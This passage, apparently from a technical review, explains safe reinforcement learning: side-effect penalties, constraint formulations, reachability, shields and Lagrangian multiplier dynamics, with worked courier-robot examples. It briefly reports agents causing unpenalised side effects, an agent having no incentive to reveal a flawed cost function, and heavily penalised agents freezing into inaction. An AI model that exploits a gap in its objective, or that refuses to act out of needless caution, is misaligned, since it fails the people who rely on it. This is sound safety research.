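Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, using 20 random seeds and discarding the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to collect a high reward regardless of whether the box could be moved back, as expected, because nothing in their training referred to the box. The difference between the two columns indicates harm better than the performance score alone, because the performance function also measures success at the task. For example, an agent that stood still for the full 100 steps would leave the box alone but score −100.

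The island navigation environment is a robustness problem and is much closer to what constrained reinforcement learning assumes. A robot must cross an island to a goal without entering the water, which would break it and end the episode. At each step the agent also receives its distance to the nearest water, and the designers want that distance to stay above zero even during training. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times, because neither had a way to use the distance.

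A constrained algorithm could easily use that distance, because somebody has already identified the danger and measured it. In the side-effects environment, the algorithm would have no cost to constrain until somebody wrote one for trapped boxes. With that cost and a limit of zero, the detour would be the best feasible policy, but the designer would have had to foresee the problem.

Leike and colleagues add a reason to take specification problems more seriously. An agent that learns to keep out of the water earns more reward, so ordinary training already pushes it to become more robust, but nothing in that training pushes it to correct a faulty reward function. The same is true of an incomplete cost function, since a robot gains nothing by revealing that the function does not penalise hitting the vase.

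Leike and colleagues defend judging an agent on a score it can't observe by saying that designers do leave things out in practice, and that they want agents to follow the spirit of an objective. The more serious limitation is that they wrote each hidden function for one particular grid, which they could do because they had built the grid and knew what could go wrong in it. Nobody has a complete performance function for a courier in a real city. A test of this kind can expose a failure but can't prove there are no others.

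### Penalties for side effects in general

If designers can't list every harm, they might instead discourage unnecessary disruption of any kind. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, develop this approach. They accept that constraints work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, but consider them too inflexible as a general rule. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A constraint against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid that, however valuable the omelette. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

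$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is a *baseline* state, $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from it, and $\beta$ is a fixed weight. A suitable weight leads the agent to walk round a vase but still break the eggs. This is the fixed penalty that Ray and colleagues wanted to avoid. The designer no longer has to list harms, but must again choose how heavily to penalise disruption.

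The choice of baseline strongly affects how the agent behaves. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people cause. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a toy restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. An agent with no penalty mostly left the sushi alone and scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. An agent penalised for differences from the starting state took the sushi off the belt and scored 0 with two of the three measures of disruption they tried.

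Another option is to compare the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. In a second toy environment, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that will break if it stays on a moving belt. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the comparison world. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems with a *stepwise* baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same kind of baseline and penalises only changes for the worse.

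The measure of disruption needs care as well. A simple one is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, but this gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible action, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss of access over all states. If the agent is in state $x$, the baseline state is $b$ and the environment has $n$ states $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the measure is

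$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\{0,\; R(b; z_i) - R(x; z_i)\}$$

In the simplest version, $R(x; z_i)$ is 1 if the agent can get from $x$ to $z_i$ and 0 if it can't. On the box problem from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the simple measure failed with every baseline, since pushing the box in either direction is strictly irreversible. Relative reachability led to nearly perfect behaviour, because a box in a corner rules out many more future states than a box pushed the other way.

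The measure still adds little penalty for further damage once several objects are broken. Suppose the robot is in a room full of vases, can go anywhere, and could break any vase at any time. Half of all possible arrangements have a given vase intact, so breaking one vase gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking $k$ gives $1 - 2^{-k}$. The measure ranks a hundred broken vases above one, but the tenth vase adds only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value and learning those weights from human feedback, which would make the method depend on human judgements after all.

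Their experiments also relied on information that a real designer would lack. For each environment, they chose the $\beta$ that gave the best score on the hidden performance function, and they used a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. Doing nothing isn't always a harmless baseline either. A car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, and the crash would spill any coffee inside, so a penalty measured against that baseline wouldn't discourage the car from spilling coffee.

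### From toy grids to larger environments

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. Its trained agents did their tasks well but tended to cause large side effects. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used SafeLife to test *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue some other goal. They observe that listing every constraint is difficult, just as writing a reward function is. With $Q_i(s,a)$ for the value the agent could still achieve on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$, $\varnothing$ for doing nothing and $N$ for the number of auxiliary goals, the agent receives

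$$R(s,a) - \frac{\beta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|$$

The auxiliary goal doesn't have to mean anything to people. Turner and colleagues used only one, which came from a small neural network trained on images from random exploration. The agents earned reward for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. The side-effect score measured how much they disturbed green cells, which the reward function didn't include. The baseline was PPO, a standard algorithm, trained without a penalty.

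| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These reductions are substantial for a method that received no information about green cells, although the agents were tested in the same environments they had trained in. A cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state led to fewer side effects in two of the tasks where little changes on its own, but the agent trained with it earned less reward. In tasks where new cells appeared at random, that agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

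The amount of caution still depends on $\beta$. When Turner and colleagues raised it to five times its default value, the agent became more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving. *RLVP* (2026) reports a related failure, which it calls the inaction trap. Agents that received penalties but no reward for the outcome ended with zero task success on every random seed. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three limitations of attainable utility preservation: it needs value estimates for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose the weight that meets a given safety target, and it gives no guarantee about how often violations occur. A cost limit was supposed to solve the second problem. A designer could in principle treat disruption as a cost and limit its total, but would then have to know how much disruption the task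 requires.

General penalties therefore reduce the designer's work but still require judgement. In SafeLife, too, the designers decided that the green cells were the ones that mattered.

### What a one-bit warning can do

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested agents built on two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the side-effects grid. In each of three rounds, an agent planned its moves, reviewed three attempts and rewrote its own instructions. Agents that were told only their reward ended with a median visible reward of 45 and a hidden performance of 35, the same as the corner-pushing result of 2017. One of them wrote itself a rule never to move away from the goal.

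Other agents also received a single bit after each step, indicating whether that step had been dangerous. Their median scores were 43 and 43 with both models. They worked out that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous and entering from the west was safe, although the warnings contained no explanation. The bit is effectively a cost function, and Gallego describes the method as roughly maximising reward subject to an expected total of zero warnings.

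The warnings came from the hidden performance function, so the experiment assumes that something already recognises the harm. Gallego addresses this circularity by arguing that judging whether a step was dangerous is a narrower task than writing rules that say what to do instead, and that a reviewer may be able to do it without being able to explain the danger. This is a more concrete version of Ray and colleagues' reply, and the box result supports it. But a reviewer would still need to know that trapped boxes matter. The instructions described a box-pushing game and gave no hint of that, so a person who read them might well have pushed the box into the corner too.

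The warnings in the main experiment were also immediate and always correct. When Gallego added false alarms on 10% or more of the harmless steps, hidden performance on the box problem fell back to 35, no better than without warnings. The experiments didn't include missed warnings, which Gallego expects to do more damage, because an agent can discount a false alarm by comparing episodes but has nothing to compare when a harm never triggers a warning.

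## The case for limiting bad outcomes instead of average cost

Even if a cost function counts every harm people care about, many control engineers would object to limiting its average. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to keep a safe distance from other traffic at every moment. A safe average distance does not prevent collisions, because one can happen in a single time step. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about aircraft, where a 0.99 probability of landing safely may not be enough.

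A limit on expected total cost lets the agent distribute its unsafe steps in any way within an episode, and it lets low-cost episodes offset very high-cost ones. The stricter limits that engineers prefer prevent one or both.

### How much an average limit allows

Costs are normally zero or positive, so Markov's inequality applies. If $C$ is the cost total of an episode and $a$ is any positive number, then

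$$\Pr(C \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{a}$$

With an average cost limit of 25, at most one episode in four can cost 100 or more. The share can't be guaranteed to be smaller, because a policy that costs 100 in a quarter of its episodes and 0 in the rest averages exactly 25. If episodes last 1,000 steps, one in forty could be unsafe from start to finish. The courier robot's best policy also reaches the bound, which is 25/40, or 62.5% of trips, for $a = 40$.

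This can happen even in a deterministic environment. Sootla and colleagues trained agents to balance a double pendulum from various starting positions. Two standard algorithms that limit average cost produced agents that prioritised safety from some positions and the task from others. Their average cost was within the limit, but some episodes looked like those of an agent trained without one.

Average cost can also rank policies differently from a formal check. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, calculated which actions a trained policy might choose if its sensor readings were slightly wrong, and measured how often all of those actions stayed within set safety margins. The policy with the lowest average cost, 1.17, passed in 97.4% of the states they checked, while their own policy,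 with an average cost of 1.52, passed in 99.1%. The formal check can also miss unsafe behaviour. A policy trained without any cost limit passed in 98.4% of states but collided in 15% of its trials.

### Four other limits

A *chance constraint* limits how often an episode goes badly:

$$\Pr(C > d) \le \delta$$

With $d = 25$ and $\delta = 0.1$, at most 10% of episodes may cost more than 25. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a common version of this constraint that limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in the episode.

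A chance constraint ignores how bad the bad episodes are. A *CVaR constraint* takes this into account by limiting conditional value at risk, the average cost total of the worst episodes. For the worst 10%, set $\alpha = 0.9$ in

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{u}\left\{u + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-u,\,0)\big]\right\} \le d$$

The best value of $u$ is the cost total at which the worst 10% of episodes begins, and the second term adds the average amount by which those episodes exceed it. More than 10% of the courier's trips cost 40, so $u$ is 40 and the second term is 0. The CVaR is therefore 40, well over the limit of 25.

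An *almost-sure constraint* applies the limit to every episode:

$$\Pr(C \le d) = 1$$

The agent may still take up to $d$ unsafe steps in each episode. A *state-wise constraint* removes that freedom as well. It uses a function $h$ that is positive in unsafe states, and requires

$$h(s_t) \le 0 \quad \text{for every step } t$$

For the courier, $h$ could be one metre minus the distance to the nearest pedestrian. Kushwaha and colleagues list requirements that naturally take this form, such as a drone's permitted range of altitudes. Another is the maximum torque of a robot's motors, because exceeding it even once can cause irreversible damage.

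These limits would change the courier's behaviour as follows:

| Limit | Largest share of trips through the square | Expected return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 25 | 62.5% | 8.5 | 25 |
| Chance constraint: at most 10% of trips cost more than 25 | 10% | 6.4 | 4 |
| CVaR of the worst 10% of trips at most 25 | 6.25% | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Almost-sure: no trip costs more than 25 | 0% | 6 | 0 |
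| State-wise: no unsafe step | 0% | 6 | 0 |

If crossing the square cost 400 instead of 40, the chance constraint would still allow it on 10% of trips, while the CVaR constraint would allow it on about 0.6%.

### Which limits imply which

For the same $d$, an almost-sure constraint implies a CVaR constraint, because if no episode's cost exceeds 25, the worst episodes can't average more than 25. A CVaR constraint implies the limit on average cost, since the average over the worst episodes is at least as high as the average over all episodes. It also implies the matching chance constraint, because if the worst 10% of episodes average no more than 25, no more than 10% can exceed 25.

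An agent can satisfy a chance constraint and still exceed the limit on average cost. If 10% of episodes have a cost of 1,000 and the rest have a cost of zero, the agent satisfies the chance constraint in the table, but its average cost is 100.

Wachi and colleagues show that an almost-sure limit on the total cost is equivalent to a limit on each step that changes over time. Each step's cost must be no more than what remains of the allowance. They also cover a limit on the *expected* cost at each step, which resembles a state-wise constraint but still averages over episodes. With a limit of 0.1, the courier could still take 10% of its trips through the square.

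Another of their results connects average limits with chance constraints:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

An average limit of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode therefore guarantees that at least 95% of episodes have none. With a limit of 25, the inequality gives no information, because a probability can't exceed 1.

### Tracking costs and pricing states

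To enforce its almost-sure constraint, *Sauté RL* updates the remaining allowance in the agent's state, $z_t$, after every step:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

Sootla and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 in their experiments, so each cost is subtracted directly from the allowance. Once the allowance $z_t$ falls below zero, the agent receives a penalty at every step instead of its usual reward. In theory the penalty is infinite, but training requires a finite value. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of extreme episodes. Penalties of 10,000 or more increased that number again, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

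The agent also has to observe its allowance. In a double pendulum experiment that hid the allowance but kept the penalty, the agent left much of the allowance unused and did its task worse. Even with the full method, a few episodes in Safety Gym exceeded the limit, so the trained agents did not meet the theoretical guarantee of staying within it with probability one.

CVaR constraints require information about the whole distribution of costs. Most constrained algorithms train a network to predict the average future cost, but He and colleagues train one to predict quantiles of that cost, from low to high. Their algorithm also keeps an estimate of $u$. For a limit on the worst 10%, it raises the estimate when more than 10% of recent episodes cost at least that much and lowers it when fewer do. A Lagrange multiplier then penalises the agent for predicted costs above $u$.

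A state-wise constraint is a separate constraint for every state, so in principle each state needs its own Lagrange multiplier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that a single multiplier for all states tends to make the agent too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in dangerous ones. A *multiplier network* solves this by taking a state as input and outputting that state's multiplier, $\lambda(s)$.

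Networks that assign a penalty weight to each state are hard to train. Even a single penalty weight lags behind the agent's behaviour, so training tends to swing between too much risk and too much caution. A network makes the swings worse because nearby states affect each other, so raising the weight at a hazard can also raise it in the safe area next to it. And once the agent stops visiting a hazard, the network may lose the high weight it had learned there.

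Zhang and colleagues make two changes. They add a penalty on the square of the violation, which acts immediately while the prices catch up. They also train the network to match a calculated target:

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\{\lambda(s) + \rho F(s),\; 0\}$$

$F(s)$ is the discounted number of unsafe steps that will follow from state $s$, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. Since $F$ is never negative, the Lagrange multipliers could only rise under a strict limit of zero. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues relax the limit to $F(s) \le 0.1$ so that the agent doesn't become too conservative. This limit allows a 10% chance of one imminent unsafe step.

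The algorithm had the best overall balance of return and cost across eight simulated tasks. The penalty weights it learned also made physical sense, rising around an obstacle as a robot's speed increased, since a faster robot needs more room to brake. The proof that the method converges is less reassuring because it assumes that the network can represent the weights exactly and that the problem is convex, which rules out misleading local solutions.

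### States from which harm is unavoidable

A state can be safe now and still lead inevitably to harm. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If a wall is 30 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, no policy can prevent the crash, but a cost function that counts collisions gives a cost of 0 until the car hits the wall.

*Reachability analysis* works out which states still offer a way to avoid harm. Yu, Ma and colleagues measure a policy by its worst future violation instead of its total:

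$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t)$$

If $h$ takes the values −3, −1, 2 and −4 during a trip, the average is −1.5, which looks safe. The maximum is 2, which reveals the violation. An algorithm can learn this maximum one step at a time, because the worst violation from now on is either the current one or the worst one from the next state on. For the safest possible policy, this gives

$$V_h^{*}(s) = \max\left\{h(s),\; \min_{a} V_h^{*}(s')\right\}$$

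where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The states where $V_h^*$ is zero or below form the *largest feasible set*, meaning all the states from which at least one policy can stay safe indefinitely. The car 30 metres from the wall is outside it.

The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies finding this set as the main challenge for algorithms of this kind. Computing the set exactly requires solving a partial differential equation, which is often intractable, so many engineers use simpler formulas that give a smaller set. Yu, Ma and colleagues object that these formulas make the agent more cautious than necessary, so they learn the set from experience instead.

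An algorithm also needs a rule for states outside the feasible set. If it tries to enforce the limit there, the multiplier grows without bound, because no behaviour can satisfy the constraint. Yu, Ma and colleagues cap the multiplier and train the agent to minimise its worst violation. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead minimises the discounted cost total in those states, and returns the agent to the feasible set if it can. Even people who reject cumulative cost as a limit can use it here, because it distinguishes a brief violation from a long one.

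### Shields

A *shield* is a separate program that checks the agent's actions and replaces unsafe ones. If the courier chose to turn into the crowded square, for example, a shield could send it down the service road instead. Shields can work both during and after training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reviews the guarantees they can provide in each phase.

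*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds shields automatically from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about the order of events. The shield needs these rules and a simplified model of the environment, but no knowledge of how the agent learns. Shielding improved learning in most of the paper's experiments.

A shield only works if it always has a safe action to offer. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) call this property *realizability* and develop a way to verify it in advance in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Realizability is closely related to the feasible set, because a shield that takes control 30 metres from the wall is too late. People also often find a shield's decisions as hard to interpret as those of the agent it supervises, as Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement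 Learning*.

### The price of strictness

Strict limits may leave no feasible policy. Suppose that on one trip in a thousand, a pedestrian steps out in front of the courier robot on the service road. The robot can be sure of avoiding every unsafe step only by staying in the depot. If it has to make the trip, it can't satisfy the constraint, though it could still meet an average limit of 25.

Safety guarantees usually depend on knowing how the environment works. He and colleagues note that shields, reachability analysis and similar safeguards typically need a known model of the system or a hand-built safety function. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* treats this as unavoidable, because a shield needs some information about which actions are safe where if the safe actions depend on the situation. Algorithms can learn that information, but the guarantee then depends on how well they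 learned it. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their method keeps an agent safe in problems with finitely many states, but acknowledge that the proof does not hold when neural networks approximate the values.

Rao and colleagues also measured how much a safety filter can reduce reward. The filter they tested overrides an ordinary task policy near the edge of the safe set. In 11 simulated environments with an adversary disturbing the robot, it kept the average cost at 0.35 or below. Their own method, which learns the task and safety together, kept it at 0.03 or below and earned more reward in ten of the 11. On one hopping task, it earned 3,267 and the filter earned 1,170. So part of the lost reward came from adding safety after learning the task, not from the strict limit.

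A cautious agent sometimes does almost nothing, even when a good solution satisfies its constraint. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a maze with two paths to the goal. The short path usually has a low cost, but a guard occasionally appears and makes the cost very high. The long path has a fixed cost within the limit. An agent with a CVaR constraint should take the long path, but when the guard was rare enough, the trained agent took neither. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long path and explored too little to correct the estimate. When they had the agent try actions whose costs were uncertain and might be low, it took the long path.

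Researchers disagree about how hard it is in general to learn to satisfy strict limits. Kushwaha and colleagues say that limits on every step are challenging and that engineers often enforce them with external filters. Wachi and colleagues say that per-step limits are easier to handle than limits on totals, in theory and practice, though they agree that requiring safety with probability one usually lowers the reward.

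### The reply from those who keep the average

Wachi and colleagues say average cost is popular partly because it is practical. It has the same mathematical form as the return, so the average of "reward minus weight times cost" is the average return minus the weight times the average cost. Algorithms designed for rewards therefore need little modification. Averages are also easy to estimate. In a test of 100 episodes, every episode contributes to the average, but only ten contribute to the CVaR of the worst 10%, and one to the CVaR of the worst 1%.

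A designer who finds the average too permissive can also lower the limit. With a limit of 1 instead of 25, at most one episode in a hundred can cost 100 or more, by Markov's inequality. For the courier, an average limit of 2.5 leads to the same policy as the CVaR limit of 25 in the table. With non-negative costs, an average limit of zero is as strict as any limit can be, because the average is zero only if the agent incurs no cost with probability one.

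Lowering the average limit isn't always a good substitute. If every trip involved five unavoidable near misses, no policy could meet an average limit of 2.5, while a CVaR limit of 25 would still allow the robot to work and rule out most trips through the square. The two parts of the reply also conflict, because a very low average is no longer easy to estimate. To be 95% confident that fewer than one episode in a thousand contains an unsafe step, a tester needs about 3,000 episodes without one, whichever kind of limit the designer chose.

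Setting a low limit doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Rao and colleagues compared their method with three algorithms that limit average cost, using a limit of zero. One of them, PPO-Lagrangian, still averaged a cost of 153 on a simulated running task, with very large differences between training runs.

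## How Lagrangian methods enforce a cost limit

PPO-Lagrangian belongs to the most common family of methods for training an agent under a cost limit. These methods adjust the penalty on cost during training to bring the agent's average cost to the limit. A theorem supports this approach, but it concerns the best return the agent can achieve within the limit and doesn't guarantee that the final policy meets the limit.

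### From a limit to a penalty

The method combines return and cost in one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is zero or positive. Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy's cost is above the limit, the opponent can push $L$ down without end by picking a huge $\lambda$. If the policy is within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, and $L$ equals the return. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the feasible policy with the highest return, which is the solution of the original problem:

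$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi, \lambda)$$

Algorithms work in the opposite order, with the minimum outside and the maximum inside. The reason is practical. For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising $L$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of $r_t - \lambda c_t$ at each step, since the remaining term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy. The result of this inner problem is the *dual function*:

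$$D(\lambda) = \max_{\pi} L(\pi, \lambda)$$

For any feasible policy, $L$ is at least as large as the return, so $D(\lambda)$ is never below the best feasible return. The algorithm searches for the $\lambda$ that minimizes $D$.

For a courier that takes the short route with probability $p$, the Lagrangian is $6 + 4p - \lambda(40p - 25)$. As with a fixed penalty, the short route is best when $\lambda$ is below 0.1, which gives $D = 10 - 15\lambda$, and the long route is best when $\lambda$ is above 0.1, which gives $D = 6 + 25\lambda$. The two lines meet at $\lambda = 0.1$, where $D$ has its minimum of 8.5, which equals the return of the optimal mixture.

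The search moves $\lambda$ downhill on $D$. The slope is −15 while the courier takes the short route and 25 while it takes the long one, which in both cases is the limit minus the policy's cost. A downhill step of size $\eta$ is therefore

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

The maximum with zero stops the multiplier from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for unsafe steps.

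### Why there is no duality gap

In many optimisation problems, swapping the maximum and the minimum changes the answer, and the difference is the *duality gap*. The courier problem would have a gap if the designer allowed only deterministic policies. $D$ would not change, because one of the two pure routes is always among the best responses to a given $\lambda$, so the minimum of $D$ would still be 8.5. But the best feasible deterministic policy earns 6, so the gap would be 2.5.

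*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap disappears when the agent may choose its actions at random, rewards and costs are bounded, and at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit. The courier's long route satisfies this last condition, known as Slater's condition.

The result isn't obvious, because averaging two policies' action probabilities doesn't generally average their expected returns. Suppose a robot can reach a shelf only by turning left at two junctions in a row. If it turns left with probability $p$ at each junction, it reaches the shelf with probability $p^2$. It always arrives when $p = 1$ and never arrives when $p = 0$, but when $p = 0.5$ it arrives a quarter of the time rather than half.

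The proof gets round this by describing a policy through its *occupation measure*, $\rho(s,a)$. This is the share of time the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with less weight on later steps. For a finite number of states and actions,

$$J_r = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad J_c = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, c(s,a)$$

Both are weighted sums, so doubling the time spent on an unsafe action doubles its contribution to the cost. Any average of two policies' occupation measures is the occupation measure of a third policy. In the shelf example, a robot that turns left half the time at the first junction and always at the second has the average of the other two policies' occupation measures, and it arrives half the time.

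The constrained problem is therefore linear in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. So a graph of the best return against the cost limit never dips below a straight line between two of its points. For the courier, the graph rises from 6 at a limit of 0 to 10 at a limit of 40, then stays flat. The slope of the rising part is 0.1, which is the Lagrange multiplier. Paternain and colleagues use the graph's shape to show that the gap is zero.

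Neural networks cannot represent every possible policy, so a small gap may remain in practice. Paternain and colleagues show that this gap is at most proportional to how far the network's policies can be from the ones it should represent. They concede that most networks in use fall short of what the theorem assumes, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network might represent the courier's choice poorly. If steering left leads to the square and steering right to the service road, a bell curve centred between the two would mostly send the robot straight ahead, into whatever is between them.

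They also tested the theory on a small grid where an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they solved the inner problem exactly for each multiplier. It shrank more slowly and stopped near zero when they took only one small step towards the solution each time. Coarser policies, which treated blocks of neighbouring cells as one state, had larger gaps, and the coarsest never learned a successful route.

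The theorem also assumes that the environment behaves in one fixed way. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with uncertain transition probabilities, in which the agent must meet its cost limit in the worst case. The duality gap in this example is positive and falls to zero only when the uncertainty disappears. Reward and cost can have different worst cases, so a single occupation measure no longer describes both.

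### The training loop

A typical Lagrangian algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for some thousands of steps, recording the rewards, the costs and the cost total of each episode.
2. Update two *critics*, networks that predict the future reward and the future cost from each state.
3. Change the policy so that it more often chooses actions that did better than the critics predicted, counting reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
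4. Compare the average cost total with the limit and update $\lambda$.

PPO-Lagrangian uses PPO for the third step, which keeps each change to the policy small. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recommend separate critics for reward and cost because $\lambda$ can change quickly, and a single critic trained on the combined reward would be out of date whenever $\lambda$ changed. They also divide the combined objective by $1 + \lambda$, so that the weights on reward and cost add up to 1 and a large multiplier doesn't cause an excessively large change in the policy. With $\lambda = 9$, for example, cost receives 90% of the weight and reward 10%.

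The theory assumes that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy for each value of the multiplier $\lambda$ before $\lambda$ changes. That would take far too much computation, so practical algorithms update the policy and $\lambda$ together. Proofs that this still works usually require $\lambda$ to change much more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that, as a result, many policies may exceed the cost limit before the penalty takes full effect.

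### The courier's multiplier never settles

Suppose the courier is a perfect learner and finds the best route for the current $\lambda$ at every update. Let $\eta$ be 0.002 and let $\lambda$ start at 0.005. Whenever the robot takes the short route, its cost is 15 above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.03. Whenever it takes the long route, its cost is 25 below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.05. After two updates $\lambda$ reaches 0.065, and from there it repeats a cycle of eight:

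| $\lambda$ | Best route | Return | Cost | Next $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.065 | Short | 10 | 40 | 0.095 |
| 0.095 | Short | 10 | 40 | 0.125 |
| 0.125 | Long | 6 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 0.075 | Short | 10 | 40 | 0.105 |
| 0.105 | Long | 6 | 0 | 0.055 |
| 0.055 | Short | 10 | 40 | 0.085 |
| 0.085 | Short | 10 | 40 | 0.115 |
| 0.115 | Long | 6 | 0 | 0.065 |

The robot takes the short route in five of the eight rows. Over the whole cycle, its average return is 8.5 and its average cost is 25, the same as the optimal mixture with $p = 0.625$. But none of the eight policies is optimal. Five exceed the cost limit by 15 on every trip, and the other three earn 2.5 less return than the limit allows.

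With a smaller step size of $\eta = 0.0002$, the multiplier ends up within 0.005 of the correct value, but the robot still switches between the two routes. It also uses the short route for the first 32 updates instead of the first four, because the penalty takes longer to build up.

The same switching appeared when Calvo-Fullana and colleagues kept the multiplier running while the agent was in use, but it did no harm because the robot went through the whole cycle. In ordinary training, an engineer stops the loop and deploys one policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues warn that one can't stop at some update and claim that the current policy is close to optimal. If the engineer stops at a random point in the courier's cycle, there is a five in eight chance of deploying a robot that crosses the square on every trip.

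The engineer could instead save all eight policies and draw one at random for each trip, which would reproduce the optimal mixture. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it impractical to store the whole sequence when the policies are large neural networks. Averaging the networks' parameters generally doesn't produce a network that behaves like the average of the policies.

They also ran the loop with small policy steps on the task in which an agent must divide its time between a base and two areas. At about update 382,000, the multiplier for one area passed the value at which the agent should have changed its behaviour, but the policy didn't change until about update 390,000. In the meantime, the multiplier kept growing and the agent fell further behind on its requirement.

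This affects how to read published results, which often average over the last part of training. *CSPO*, for instance, reports averages over the last 100 of 500 rounds. For the courier, such an average would not describe any of its policies. Neural policies usually change more gradually and can randomise, so the mismatch is rarely so extreme. An engineer who intends to use the final policy should still test it in new episodes, with the multiplier and the network frozen.

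### Controlling the multiplier

Swings also occur when the policy changes gradually. Suppose each update moves the courier's $p$ slightly, in proportion to $4 - 40\lambda$, which is how much better the short route currently scores than the long one. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above 25, so it peaks when the cost returns to 25. By then $\lambda$ is well above 0.1 and $p$ is still falling, so the cost drops far below the limit. The multiplier then falls until the cost climbs back to 25, and overshoots in the other direction. If the steps are very small, $p$ and $\lambda$ circle the solution indefinitely.

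Stooke and colleagues recognised this lag of a quarter of a cycle as typical of a badly tuned *integral controller*, which responds to the accumulated error. The ordinary multiplier update is such a controller, since $\lambda$ is essentially $\eta$ times the sum of all past differences between cost and limit. Engineers often add two more terms, giving a *PID* (proportional, integral, derivative) controller. At each update the algorithm calculates

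$$\Delta = J_c - d, \qquad I \leftarrow \max(0,\; I + \Delta), \qquad \partial = \max(0,\; J_c - J_c^{\text{prev}})$$

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

where $J_c^{\text{prev}}$ is the cost at the previous update and the designer chooses the strengths $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$.

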